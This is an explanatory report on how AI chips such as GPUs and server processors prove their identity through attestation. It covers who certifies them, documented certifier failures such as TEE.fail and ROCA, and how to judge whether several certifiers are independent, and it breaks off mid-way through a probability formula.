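# Trust anchors and certifier failure in AI chip attestation

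## How an AI chip proves what it is, and who vouches for it

In attestation, a computing device sends a distant party a signed statement of which chip it is, what firmware it has loaded and whether its protections are on. This report concerns the processors that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. Anyone can make up a key and sign with it, so the recipient can rely on the statement only if a body it already trusts, called a certifier, has vouched for the key. Today the certifier is nearly always the chip maker, but data-centre operators, test laboratories, inspectors and governments can also vouch for things, including some that a chip maker cannot know.

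Attestation has three main uses for AI chips. In confidential computing, a customer who rents a machine wants proof that its operator cannot read the data on it. In export control, a government wants to know that a chip sold abroad is still with the buyer it approved. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe location checks that would let owners show this cheaply. In treaty verification, states that agreed to limit AI development would want evidence about each other's chips. Confidential computing is a commercial product, but the other two uses are much less developed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that US export controls assume end use can be checked after sale but do not provide a way to check it, and that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

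### Signatures, certificates and trust anchors

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A successful check shows that the message was signed with the private key, but not who holds that key.

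A certificate supplies the missing fact. It is a short signed file in which an issuer states that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. Checking the issuer's signature requires the issuer's own public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher issuer. The resulting chain ends at the trust anchor, a key that the checker stored beforehand and accepts without further proof. The last file in the chain is usually a root certificate, which its owner signed with its own key, so it proves nothing by itself and has authority only because the checker chose to store it.

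*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a trust anchor as a public key and data that limits the kinds of information for which the key's owner is authoritative. A checker can therefore accept a chip maker's key only for statements about that maker's chips.

Attestation also needs measurements and nonces. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware or software, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checker sends with its request. The signed reply must include this number, so an attacker cannot replay a valid reply from an earlier check.

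### The roles in an attestation

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their attestation architecture, RFC 9334, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. The architecture is independent of any maker's hardware. The device that produces the attestation is the attester. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, issues signed statements, called endorsements, that the device measures itself correctly and guards its keys. A reference value provider, also typically the manufacturer, publishes the measurements that acceptable firmware should have. The verifier compares the attestation with the endorsements and reference values under a policy set by the verifier's owner, and signs a result. The relying party then acts on that result under its own policy. One organisation may fill several of these roles. For its own GPUs, NVIDIA is the endorser,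 the reference value provider and, if the customer uses its cloud service, the verifier.

In confidential computing, the attester is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. Intel's current TEE for servers is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect an entire virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, and how NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection across an encrypted link to the GPU. The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026) treats the processor's TEE as the part that establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing to it.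 A rented AI server therefore needs attestations from both the processor and the GPU, which are often made by different companies.

### One rented server, from factory to decision

Suppose a company wants to run a valuable model on a rented server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs. Much of the proof of what those chips are exists before the company rents the server. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable device identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for the key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting traffic between an H100 GPU's software and hardware, because NVIDIA leaves many details undocumented.

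Intel's part comes later, when the operator first boots the server. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that the start-up firmware prepares a manifest listing every processor in the machine, along with encrypted keys they share, and the operator sends it to Intel. Intel's registration service checks that the manifest comes from a genuine, unrevoked platform. Intel then stores the root keys from which it derives the machine's certificates. The operator has to register again after adding or swapping a processor. If Intel declines to issue a certificate, the machine cannot complete Intel's attestation, whatever its condition.

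The customer's software, running inside the protected virtual machine, asks for proof. The Intel hardware produces a report containing measurements of that virtual machine. A small shielded Intel program, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report came from the same host and signs it. Intel calls the signed report a quote.

The GPU instead derives an attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its own firmware, and the device identity key signs a certificate for that attestation key. The GPU then signs a report of 64 measurement records covering firmware and configuration.

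The verifier next follows each signature up to the maker's root. Intel (2020) specified its chain for SGX, an older TEE whose attestation machinery TDX reuses.

| | NVIDIA H100 GPU | Intel server processor |
|---|---|---|
| Trust anchor | NVIDIA's root certificate | Intel's SGX root certificate, valid to the end of 2049 |
| Certificates in between | Model certificate, then provisioner certificate | One for machines with several processor packages, another for those with a single package; about 15 years |
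| Certificate for the individual device | Device identity certificate | Provisioning certificate, which carries a 16-byte chip ID; about 7 years |
| Key that signs the attestation | Derived from the fused secret and the firmware measurements | Held by the quoting enclave; the provisioning key signs proof that it arose on genuine hardware |

AMD processors can sign attestation reports with either of two keys, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). The ordinary key, called VCEK, derives from the chip itself. The alternative, VLEK, derives from a seed that AMD keeps for each cloud provider registered with it, so a report signed with VLEK also ties the machine to that provider. AMD certifies both keys and puts the chip ID in the attestation, whereas Intel puts it in the certificate.

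NVIDIA also controls certification for other parts of its AI servers. For the switch trays that connect GPUs, it lists a root authority, an intermediate authority kept at headquarters and, below that, authorities in each factory that sign certificates for individual devices. NVIDIA (2026) does not support third-party certificates for the security chips that guard firmware on these boards, so owners cannot use a certifier of their own.

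Gu and colleagues found that the verifier discards the root certificate supplied with the GPU's chain and uses its own stored copy. Three of the chain's five certificates, including the root, come from the NVIDIA driver, and a compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain to match. The verifier then queries NVIDIA's online status service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain. This check matters because the certificates almost never expire. In the sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's device chain expires on December 31, 9999.

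So far the verifier has established that genuine chips signed the reports. To check their firmware, it reads the driver and firmware versions from the GPU's report and fetches the matching reference values from NVIDIA, in a signed file called a reference integrity manifest. According to the IETF wiki, NVIDIA's public collection of these files includes entries for GPU drivers, network cards and switches. The verifier checks the file's signature and compares each measurement with its reference value, and a single mismatch fails the GPU. Intel likewise signs the data that show which versions of its own components are up to date. But Intel lets whoever checks the quote decide what the measurements of the customer's virtual machine should be, so the customer need not rely on a chip maker for those values.

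In Intel's combined service, Intel and NVIDIA divide these comparisons between them. Intel checks its own quote and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's remote verifier, which returns a signed token. Intel checks the signature on that token and includes it in a token of its own. One true-or-false field gives the overall result for all eight GPUs, and the fields beneath it give details for each, such as its unique identifier and whether debugging is disabled.

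The customer is the relying party and makes the final decision. If the result satisfies its policy, the customer might release the key that decrypts its model. Otherwise, the model stays encrypted.

Intel describes its service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers. The two are run separately, but they judge different chips. Intel has no separate knowledge of whether a GPU is genuine and passes on NVIDIA's finding, while NVIDIA's service does not evaluate the Intel quote. The customer therefore has to trust both companies, and neither checks the other's finding. Customers who run the verifier on their own machines still depend on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local program does the checking itself but gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

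### Four kinds of certifier

All of this establishes that the chips are genuine and run the firmware their makers intended, but for some decisions the maker's certification isn't enough. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. It wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. They suggest that an owner could run its own endorser, which would vouch only for those machines.

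An operator can say who holds a chip and where. Sakurai points out that existing attestation generally cannot, because a machine in a guarded data centre and an identical one on an attacker's workbench produce equally genuine reports. AMD's provider-specific key is a partial exception. This limitation became urgent in 2025, when researchers demonstrated practical attacks on TEEs by people with physical access to the machine. It is even more basic for export control, where the regulator wants to know who has the chip. *Attestation in the age of AI* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026) observes that customers draw some comfort from the separation of vendor and cloud operator, which makes collusion less likely, but that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. A provider that attests its own chips in its own buildings is both maker and operator, so its customers lose that separation.

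Neither the maker nor the operator is well placed to judge whether the design and firmware are any good. A matching measurement shows that the firmware is the version the maker published, but a flawed version would match too. Judging quality takes a laboratory or an outside reviewer. Gu and colleagues, for example, scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode and found that 1,042 fields, or 0.02 percent, still returned non-zero values to the untrusted host. NVIDIA has not publicly explained what most of these registers do. They also found that part of the command traffic between the processor and GPU was unencrypted, which would let an attacker follow which commands ran and possibly reorder or repeat them. Attestation is not designed to reveal such weaknesses, because it only compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA itself publishes. Gu and colleagues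 could not reach a verdict on one of the six data paths they studied, the one used by ordinary GPU programs, because the software is closed.

The Trusted Computing Group proposes two ways to make such review affordable: a single vetted audit that every cloud customer can rely on, and publication of the deployed software with a public log that the operator cannot alter unnoticed. The group concedes that the log guarantees only that people can inspect the software. Someone still has to inspect it and vouch for the findings by name, which makes that reviewer a certifier.

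An attestation describes only the device that produces it, so a thousand valid attestations don't rule out another thousand undeclared chips in a warehouse. Accounting for every chip requires an inspector who can search for undeclared hardware or, failing that, a company that reports its whole stock and is accountable for the report's accuracy. Ansari compared current rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of telling whether a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. For treaties, Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model and argues for tamper-evident hardware over tamper-proof hardware, which is probably unachievable against a state.

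Chip makers hold some of the information an inspector would want. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its remote verifier, the service collects internet addresses and each GPU's unique identity. This information could help confirm a declared inventory, but it would not reveal a GPU whose owner never contacts the service, and anyone hiding chips has good reason to avoid contacting it.

The four bodies vouch for different facts, so one can't stand in for another, and it only makes sense to count certifiers separately for each fact. For example, ten endorsements from makers don't establish where a chip is, and an inspector can count every chip correctly without verifying the firmware.

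### False acceptance and lock-out

Whatever fact a scheme checks, it can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is accepting a chip or claim that should fail, and a lock-out is refusing a legitimate chip, owner or certifier. The false-acceptance rate is measured as a share of the cases that should fail, and the lock-out rate as a share of the cases that should pass. A scheme can easily bring the first rate to zero by refusing everyone, or the second by accepting everyone, so either rate alone is of little use in judging it.

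Security engineers worry mostly about false acceptance, and the standard architecture reflects that priority. Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat a device as non-compliant until it has a satisfactory result. They list an unreachable verifier as one way the process can fail, so an outage has the same effect as a forgery. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's remote verifier is slow or unavailable, the combined service issues no token, and that in a long delay the nonce may expire before the request completes. Intel's own verification data expire after 30 days, so a sound processor can fail attestation if the operator's copy is out of date.

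A certifier's deliberate decision can also make a working machine fail attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that when NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind a reference manifest, the driver or firmware in question is no longer usable and users must switch to another version. Safety may require the revocation, even though the owner's machine still works.

Locking out AI hardware is expensive. The Trusted Computing Group notes that an AI supercomputer with hundreds of racks needs nearly every component working, and that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected.

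Whether a false acceptance or a lock-out is worse depends on the use. A confidential-computing customer may permanently lose control of a model or private data after a false acceptance, whereas a lock-out means some hours of lost time and perhaps a change of provider. In export control, the government is harmed when a smuggled chip passes, and a lawful owner is harmed when a legitimate chip fails. Between rival states, a lock-out may be the more dangerous error, because a failed check on a legitimate chip can look like cheating, and the state that sees the failure has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

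## How certifiers fail, alone and together

A certifier fails when a verifier accepts a false statement on its authority, even if the certifier did not lie. Someone may extract a signing key from a chip, find a flaw that lets forged signatures pass, or steal a key from the certifier's computers. A test laboratory may approve a faulty product in good faith. A maker may also lie, willingly or because a state compels it. All of these failures have documented cases, though some involve identity cards and cipher machines, which have a longer history of outside certification than AI chips do.

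### Keys extracted from server processors

In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on TEEs, named WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and gives an attacker access to the traffic between memory and processor. The processor encrypts that traffic, but in current server TEEs the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, which an attacker can exploit.

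In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University obtained a signing key that let them forge attestations for Intel's SGX on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. The attack took under 45 minutes and the equipment cost under $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data encrypted, and received the master secret that protects its transactions.

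Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an even cheaper device, Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and that both methods can reach SGX attestation keys.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and to TDX. The researchers report that they extracted a provisioning key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. This key certifies a machine's attestation key, so they could certify their own attestation keys and then sign any claim about a virtual machine. One of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

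AMD fared better as a certifier. The team obtained signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD server, which is a serious breach for that software's owner, but they did not report obtaining the key that signs AMD's attestations. Sakurai points out that, unlike AMD's design, SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can access it.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The number of affected machines matters less than one might expect, because a key stolen from one machine can be used on others. According to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, even a computer with another company's processor can use the key to pass as a protected Intel machine. A relying party that accepts any genuine Intel chip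 can therefore be deceived with a key stolen from the worst-guarded one, wherever it is. Intel can revoke a leaked key, as it did in November 2025 for the one used in the researchers' public demonstration, but only after learning of the leak.

The underlying weakness was already known. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in March 2021, includes a table showing that the server version of SGX offers no protection against hardware attackers who alter or replay memory. According to a note beneath the table, confidentiality holds only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not one who watches it change. But people overestimated the cost of an attack. Earlier work had put a suitable interposer set-up at around $170,000, and Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

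### What TEE.fail means for NVIDIA's GPUs

Goodin writes that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chip makers. For NVIDIA this is true in effect, but the attack was indirect. The researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel attestation for the processor. They did not extract a key from a GPU.

This attack worked because the GPU's report is not bound to the virtual machine that the GPU is supposed to serve. The signature and firmware measurements are genuine, but they describe a GPU somewhere else. A nonce doesn't help, since the other GPU can sign a fresh one on request. Normally, trusted code running in the processor's TEE checks the GPU attached to it. But if an attacker can forge the processor's attestation, nothing in the GPU's report reveals the substitution.

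Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for deploying software in TDX. They ran two applications built on it, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the affected GPUs.

How much harm a borrowed report does depends on what the relying party wanted to know. For a confidential computing customer, the failure is complete, because the customer may release its model's key to a machine whose operator can read everything. For a regulator counting chips, the report still shows that a particular genuine GPU exists and that whoever answered can reach it, but not that the GPU is in the declared server or even the declared country. If two servers relied on the same borrowed GPU, the regulator could catch the duplicate by comparing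 unique identifiers, but an owner with a spare GPU elsewhere would pass that check.

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with trust controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. But TEE.fail forged TDX attestation, so protection in this case depends almost entirely on the physical controls.

### The makers' reply about physical attacks

Intel and AMD both responded to the research by saying that their TEEs were never meant to withstand someone with physical access. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and said that TEE.fail changed nothing. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller memory protection would significantly raise the cost of ownership.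 Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors with a microcode update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

The reply is reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers or a remote administrator. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attack there would take several people who knew what was going on, and one of them might talk. But a trusted employee might still manage it. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes according to the essay, and only three according to Goodin. One version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, and the attacker only has to connect it once.

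The reply fails when the party holding the chip is the one under suspicion, such as the buyer in export control or the other state in a treaty. Either could work on a chip for months with bulky equipment, without needing to hide the work, and could accept ruining a few chips. Blockchain networks that let anyone join already have this problem, which is why the researchers chose them as targets.

A relying party cannot easily tell whether the reply applies to its own case either, because an attestation gives no evidence of the processor's location, as Rezabek (2026) also notes. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run it in a basement and get an Intel attestation that looks the same as one from a Google data centre. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms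 they trust. For that they need separate proof of who has custody of the machine, which a later section covers.

Goodin found that all three makers, along with many of their customers, promote TEEs for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a leading threat. Moore, chief executive of the security company RunZero, told him it was surprising to see physical access declared out of scope "when it's the entire point". Some customers have added their own defences. Meta said that WhatsApp's set-up would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD processors underneath.

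Some attacks on attestation need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes BadFuse, a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version so that a chip running old firmware can't pass as updated. Someone with the root seed can compute all of those keys and, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains, forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. AMD has patched the attack's first point of entry, but anyone who already has a leaked seed can still forge reports.

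Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, describes a second such attack, Mior, which can fake the signed report of what an AMD-protected virtual machine is running. The attacker must control the start-up firmware and the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. A cloud operator, the party SEV-SNP is meant to keep out, normally controls both. The argument about physical access doesn't apply to either attack.

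### Forged updates and stolen certificates

AMD had a different kind of failure in 2025, when Google's security researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out instructions. A processor should load microcode only if AMD has signed it, but the check relied on an insecure hash function. Other people could therefore produce microcode that the processor would accept as AMD's own, even though AMD's private key had not leaked.

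Malicious microcode could undo SEV-SNP's protections while the machine still attested as a genuine AMD processor. An attacker needed administrator control of the machine but no special equipment. AMD first listed its Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected and later added Zen 5. Together, these generations make up most of the processors it had sold since 2017. The flaw that allowed this had been in the product line for about seven years when Google reported it to AMD in September 2024. A customer can check for AMD's fix using the version numbers in the attestation report, but an attacker can forge those numbers on a Milan chip whose root seed has leaked.

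Thieves can also take a key from the certifier's own network. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and then leaked some of what it stole, including two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Within days, malware signed with them was circulating. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them to stay compatible with old software. An expiry date helps only if it is enforced, and the device certificates in NVIDIA's GPU attestation are set to last practically forever.

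GPU attestation did not rely on the stolen keys. The damage would have been much greater if the thieves had taken a key from one of the authorities that certify devices at the factory. An attacker with such a key could invent as many "genuine" chips as they wanted until somebody noticed, whereas a key extracted from one chip provides only that chip's identity.

### Laboratories that missed a flaw

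Outside testing is the usual way to address doubts about a chip maker. In Common Criteria, the best-known scheme for security chips, licensed laboratories test a product against published requirements and a government body issues the certificate. The German chip maker Infineon had its security chips certified at high levels under this scheme, but researchers twice found a serious flaw that the laboratories had missed.

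The first flaw, ROCA, was in an Infineon software library that generated keys for RSA, a common signature method. The library had been in use since at least 2012. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that an attacker could compute the private key from the public key alone and then sign as the rightful holder. They estimated that the computation would cost at most about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key and under $100 for a 1,024-bit key. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, most of them on Estonian identity cards, and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times larger. ROCA affected attestation directly because the library was also in security chips that laptops use to attest to their start-up software.

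In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in how Infineon's chips compute another type of signature. An attacker with roughly 10,000 euros' worth of equipment and a few minutes' physical access to an opened device could recover the device's private key. Roche demonstrated this on the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, which an attacker can clone once they have the key. By his count, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels.

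The eighty evaluations all covered products that contained the same code, the laboratories worked to the same requirements, and the scheme lets a later evaluation build on the results of an earlier one. If the shared method can't detect a flaw, the eightieth evaluation will miss it just as the first did. The two cases show that the number of approvals is a poor guide to the chance that all of them are wrong. The laboratories may still have been useful, since there is no public count of the flaws they caught before products went on sale.

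### A maker that works for a state

There appears to be no public case of a chip maker forging attestations for a government. The clearest documented example of a maker's collusion is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. They arranged for it to sell machines whose encryption they could break. Its customers over the years included more than 120 countries. The BND left in the 1990s and the CIA in 2018. Some customers had suspicions well before then, but the full story came out only in 2020, when *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF published it from internal histories.

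A chip maker could do something similar with little technical difficulty. It holds the root key, so it can issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. It may also be able to forge attestations from real chips. Johnson and colleagues state that Intel keeps a copy of the provisioning root key built into each processor, in addition to the root keys it stores when an operator registers a server. Sakurai writes that TEE makers in general know either the attestation key or the secret behind it. A forgery made with such a key would carry a real chip's identifier, and a verifier could not distinguish it from an attestation made by that chip.

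According to *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022), it is fairly safe to assume that makers won't attack their own TEEs indiscriminately, but the risk from them can't be dismissed. Forging attestations wholesale would destroy a maker's business once it came to light, but forging a few for selected targets might never be discovered.

Government compulsion is harder to assess. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that a US national security letter could force a chip maker to hand over signing keys, though it acknowledges that this part of its argument is speculative. These letters demand records and come with a gag order, and the government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay probably overstates what they can do, since US law limits them to certain customer and transaction records. A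 demand for keys would need a court order or some other legal power, and it is unclear whether a court would grant such an order. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. She treats compelled disclosure of customer data as a real threat, which the technology is meant to make too expensive to carry out. But she sees no business sense in a company ordering theft from its own customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions. That is a fair point about a company acting on its own account, but it is much weaker when a state gives the order, the target is a foreign military programme and the whistleblower would be breaking the law.

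### The cases side by side

| Case | What could pass as genuine | What was exposed | Cost to the attacker | Time before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | An unprotected computer, as an SGX machine | Intel servers with SGX and DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Weakness on record since 2021 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Altered memory, as intact | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under 50 euros | Weakness on record since 2021 (Intel) |
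| TEE.fail (2025) | An unprotected computer, as a TDX machine with a confidential GPU | Intel servers with DDR5 memory, and the GPUs that rely on them | Under $1,000 | Weakness on record since 2021 |
| AMD microcode (2025) | Anyone's microcode, as AMD's | Most AMD processors sold since 2017 | Administrator control of the machine | About 7 years |
| NVIDIA certificates (2022) | Malware, as an NVIDIA driver | Windows computers that accepted old signatures | Unknown; one network intrusion | Days |
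| ROCA (2017) | A forger, as the holder of a card or chip | 760,000 confirmed keys, probably far more | Up to about $40,000 per 2,048-bit key | At least 5 years |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | A clone, as the original device | Infineon security chips with the affected code | About 10,000 euros | 14 years |
| Crypto AG (2020) | A breakable cipher machine, as a sound one | Customers in more than 120 countries | About $5.75 million | About 50 years |

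The costs for the three memory attacks and EUCLEAK cover the researchers' equipment, while the ROCA figure is an estimate of computing charges. Nobody has a good count of the devices exposed in most of these cases. The last column gives the time from the start of the weakness to its disclosure, except for NVIDIA, where it runs from the theft.

Cost is a surprisingly poor predictor of how long a failure lasts. The theft from NVIDIA became public within days because the thieves wanted attention. The failures that lasted longest were those in which the certifier itself was mistaken or dishonest. Checking the signature could not have helped in those cases, because the signature was valid and the signed statement was false. The table can't provide a failure rate because it contains only failures that somebody discovered and published, and successful collusion is the kind least likely to appear.

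### Several certifiers failing at once

A second certifier is useful if it is likely to be right when the first is wrong. Memory encryption shows that even competitors can fail in the same way. The original SGX, on personal computers, used a tree of counters to detect altered or outdated memory. Johnson and colleagues explain that each additional level of the tree protects eight times as much memory but requires another memory access, which slows the system down. Intel wanted to increase the protected memory from a few hundred megabytes to a terabyte, so it dropped the tree and adopted simpler, deterministic encryption for servers. AMD, which also had to protect entire virtual machines, ended up with deterministic encryption too.

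Both companies had the same customers, who wanted a lot of protected memory with little loss of speed. Meeting that demand led both to the same weakness, without either needing to copy the other. When the price of an interposer collapsed, both companies' products became much cheaper to attack.

Researchers are still finding attacks that exploit this weakness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that drops writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Neither Intel's nor AMD's server TEEs check whether memory is up to date. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and reports that both makers again called the attack outside their threat models. The researchers could forge attestations on Intel's TDX, but the effect on AMD was more limited. The damage from TEE.fail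 was also unequal. A shared design makes two certifiers more likely to fail in the same month, but they won't necessarily fail equally badly.

NVIDIA's attestation failed along with Intel's because the GPU relied on the Intel processor to attest to the connection between them. The loss of the processor's key was therefore enough to defeat both, so a customer who counted Intel and NVIDIA as two safeguards had only one.

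Certifiers that appear independent can also have an undisclosed common owner. Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to vouch that a website's key belongs to that website. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated two of them, WoSign in China and StartCom in Israel, which had separate root certificates. It found that WoSign had bought StartCom the previous year without making the disclosure Mozilla's rules required, and that StartCom had begun issuing certificates with WoSign's systems. Mozilla also concluded that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both companies.

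### A checklist for independence

These cases suggest six things to check before counting two certifiers as two.

| What they may share | Question to ask | Where the question comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Would one method of attack work against both? | Deterministic memory encryption at Intel and AMD |
| Code | Do both depend on the same library or firmware, perhaps from a supplier? | Infineon's libraries inside many brands of product |
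| Foundry | Does one factory make both chips or install their keys? | Reasoning only; none of the cases here involves a foundry |
| Owner | Who ultimately controls each of them? | WoSign and StartCom; Crypto AG |
| Jurisdiction | Could one government compel both? | Makers' copies of chip keys; Crypto AG |
| Income | Does either depend on money from the party it judges? | Laboratories whose fees come from the makers they test |

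The evidence behind these questions is uneven. Actual failures support the questions about design, code and ownership. The question about income rests on a plausible motive, since the maker usually pays for its own Common Criteria evaluation, but nothing shows that payment was why the laboratories missed Infineon's flaws. Crypto AG complicates the question about jurisdiction, because its customers chose a company in neutral Switzerland and could not tell from its location who controlled it.

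Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which certify most of the hardware in AI servers, do rather badly on this list. Intel and AMD share the weakness in memory encryption. Much of the three companies' firmware is closed, so outsiders can't fully check what code they share. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes AMD's processors and NVIDIA's AI GPUs, though Intel makes the main parts of its server processors itself. Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would take about a tenth of its shares, and the following month NVIDIA agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. All three companies have their headquarters in the United States and earn much of their money from the same few cloud providers.

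Whether two certifiers are independent depends on the type of failure, so it is better to consider each type separately. Intel and AMD count as two certifiers against a thief who breaks into one company's network, but as one against a government that can compel both, and as little more than one against attacks on the memory bus. The next section covers how these common causes affect error rates.

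A chip maker and the cloud provider that houses its chips seem a better pairing, because they differ in design, code and usually ownership, and a stolen chip key doesn't give anyone the provider's signature. But if both are American companies, one government can approach both. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a government with the maker's keys and the provider's control of the machine would defeat the TEE entirely, although neither would be enough alone. The paper adds that spreading work among more operators helps to expose a false result, because one honest operator can contradict the others. It also makes a secret harder to keep, because the secret could leak from any operator who holds it.

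## How many certifiers are enough

A second certifier lowers the risk of false acceptance only if it vouches for the same claim as the first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw this distinction for treaties between states. They divide the work of checking a treaty into four subgoals. Inspectors must establish that developers produced their declared models as they say they did, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres can account for all their computing, and that nobody is running a hidden one. All four have to hold. Baker and colleagues also describe six layers of verification, among them security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and whistleblower programmes. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The layers can therefore back each other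 up, while the subgoals cannot. (Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and most of the technical ones don't exist yet.)

Suppose a regulator needs four different facts about each chip and has one certifier for each fact. If each certifier wrongly refuses 5 percent of legitimate chips, about 18.5 percent of legitimate chips will fail at least one check, and each fact will still depend on a single certifier.

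Some claims can have many certifiers and others hardly more than one. *Proof of Trusted Execution* (Habib, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a blockchain in which a block of transactions becomes final once TEEs from several different makers have attested to the same computation. That works because Intel, AMD and Amazon hardware can all run the same program. But only NVIDIA can confirm from its own records that a key belongs to an NVIDIA GPU. A claim about a chip's location can have several certifiers, because an operator, an auditor, a customs service and an inspector could each check by separate means whether the chip is where its owner says it is.

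### Requiring k of n endorsements

Suppose n certifiers can judge the same claim, and the relying party accepts it if at least k endorse it. Let p be the chance that a certifier endorses a false claim, and q the chance that it refuses a true one or cannot be reached. Assume for now that all certifiers have the same p and q and fail independently.

A false acceptance needs at least k false endorsements, so its probability is

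$$F = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly i certifiers vouch falsely, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of picking which i they are. A lock-out happens when so many refuse that fewer than k are left, which takes at least n−k+1 refusals:

$$L = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, q^{i} (1-q)^{n-i}$$

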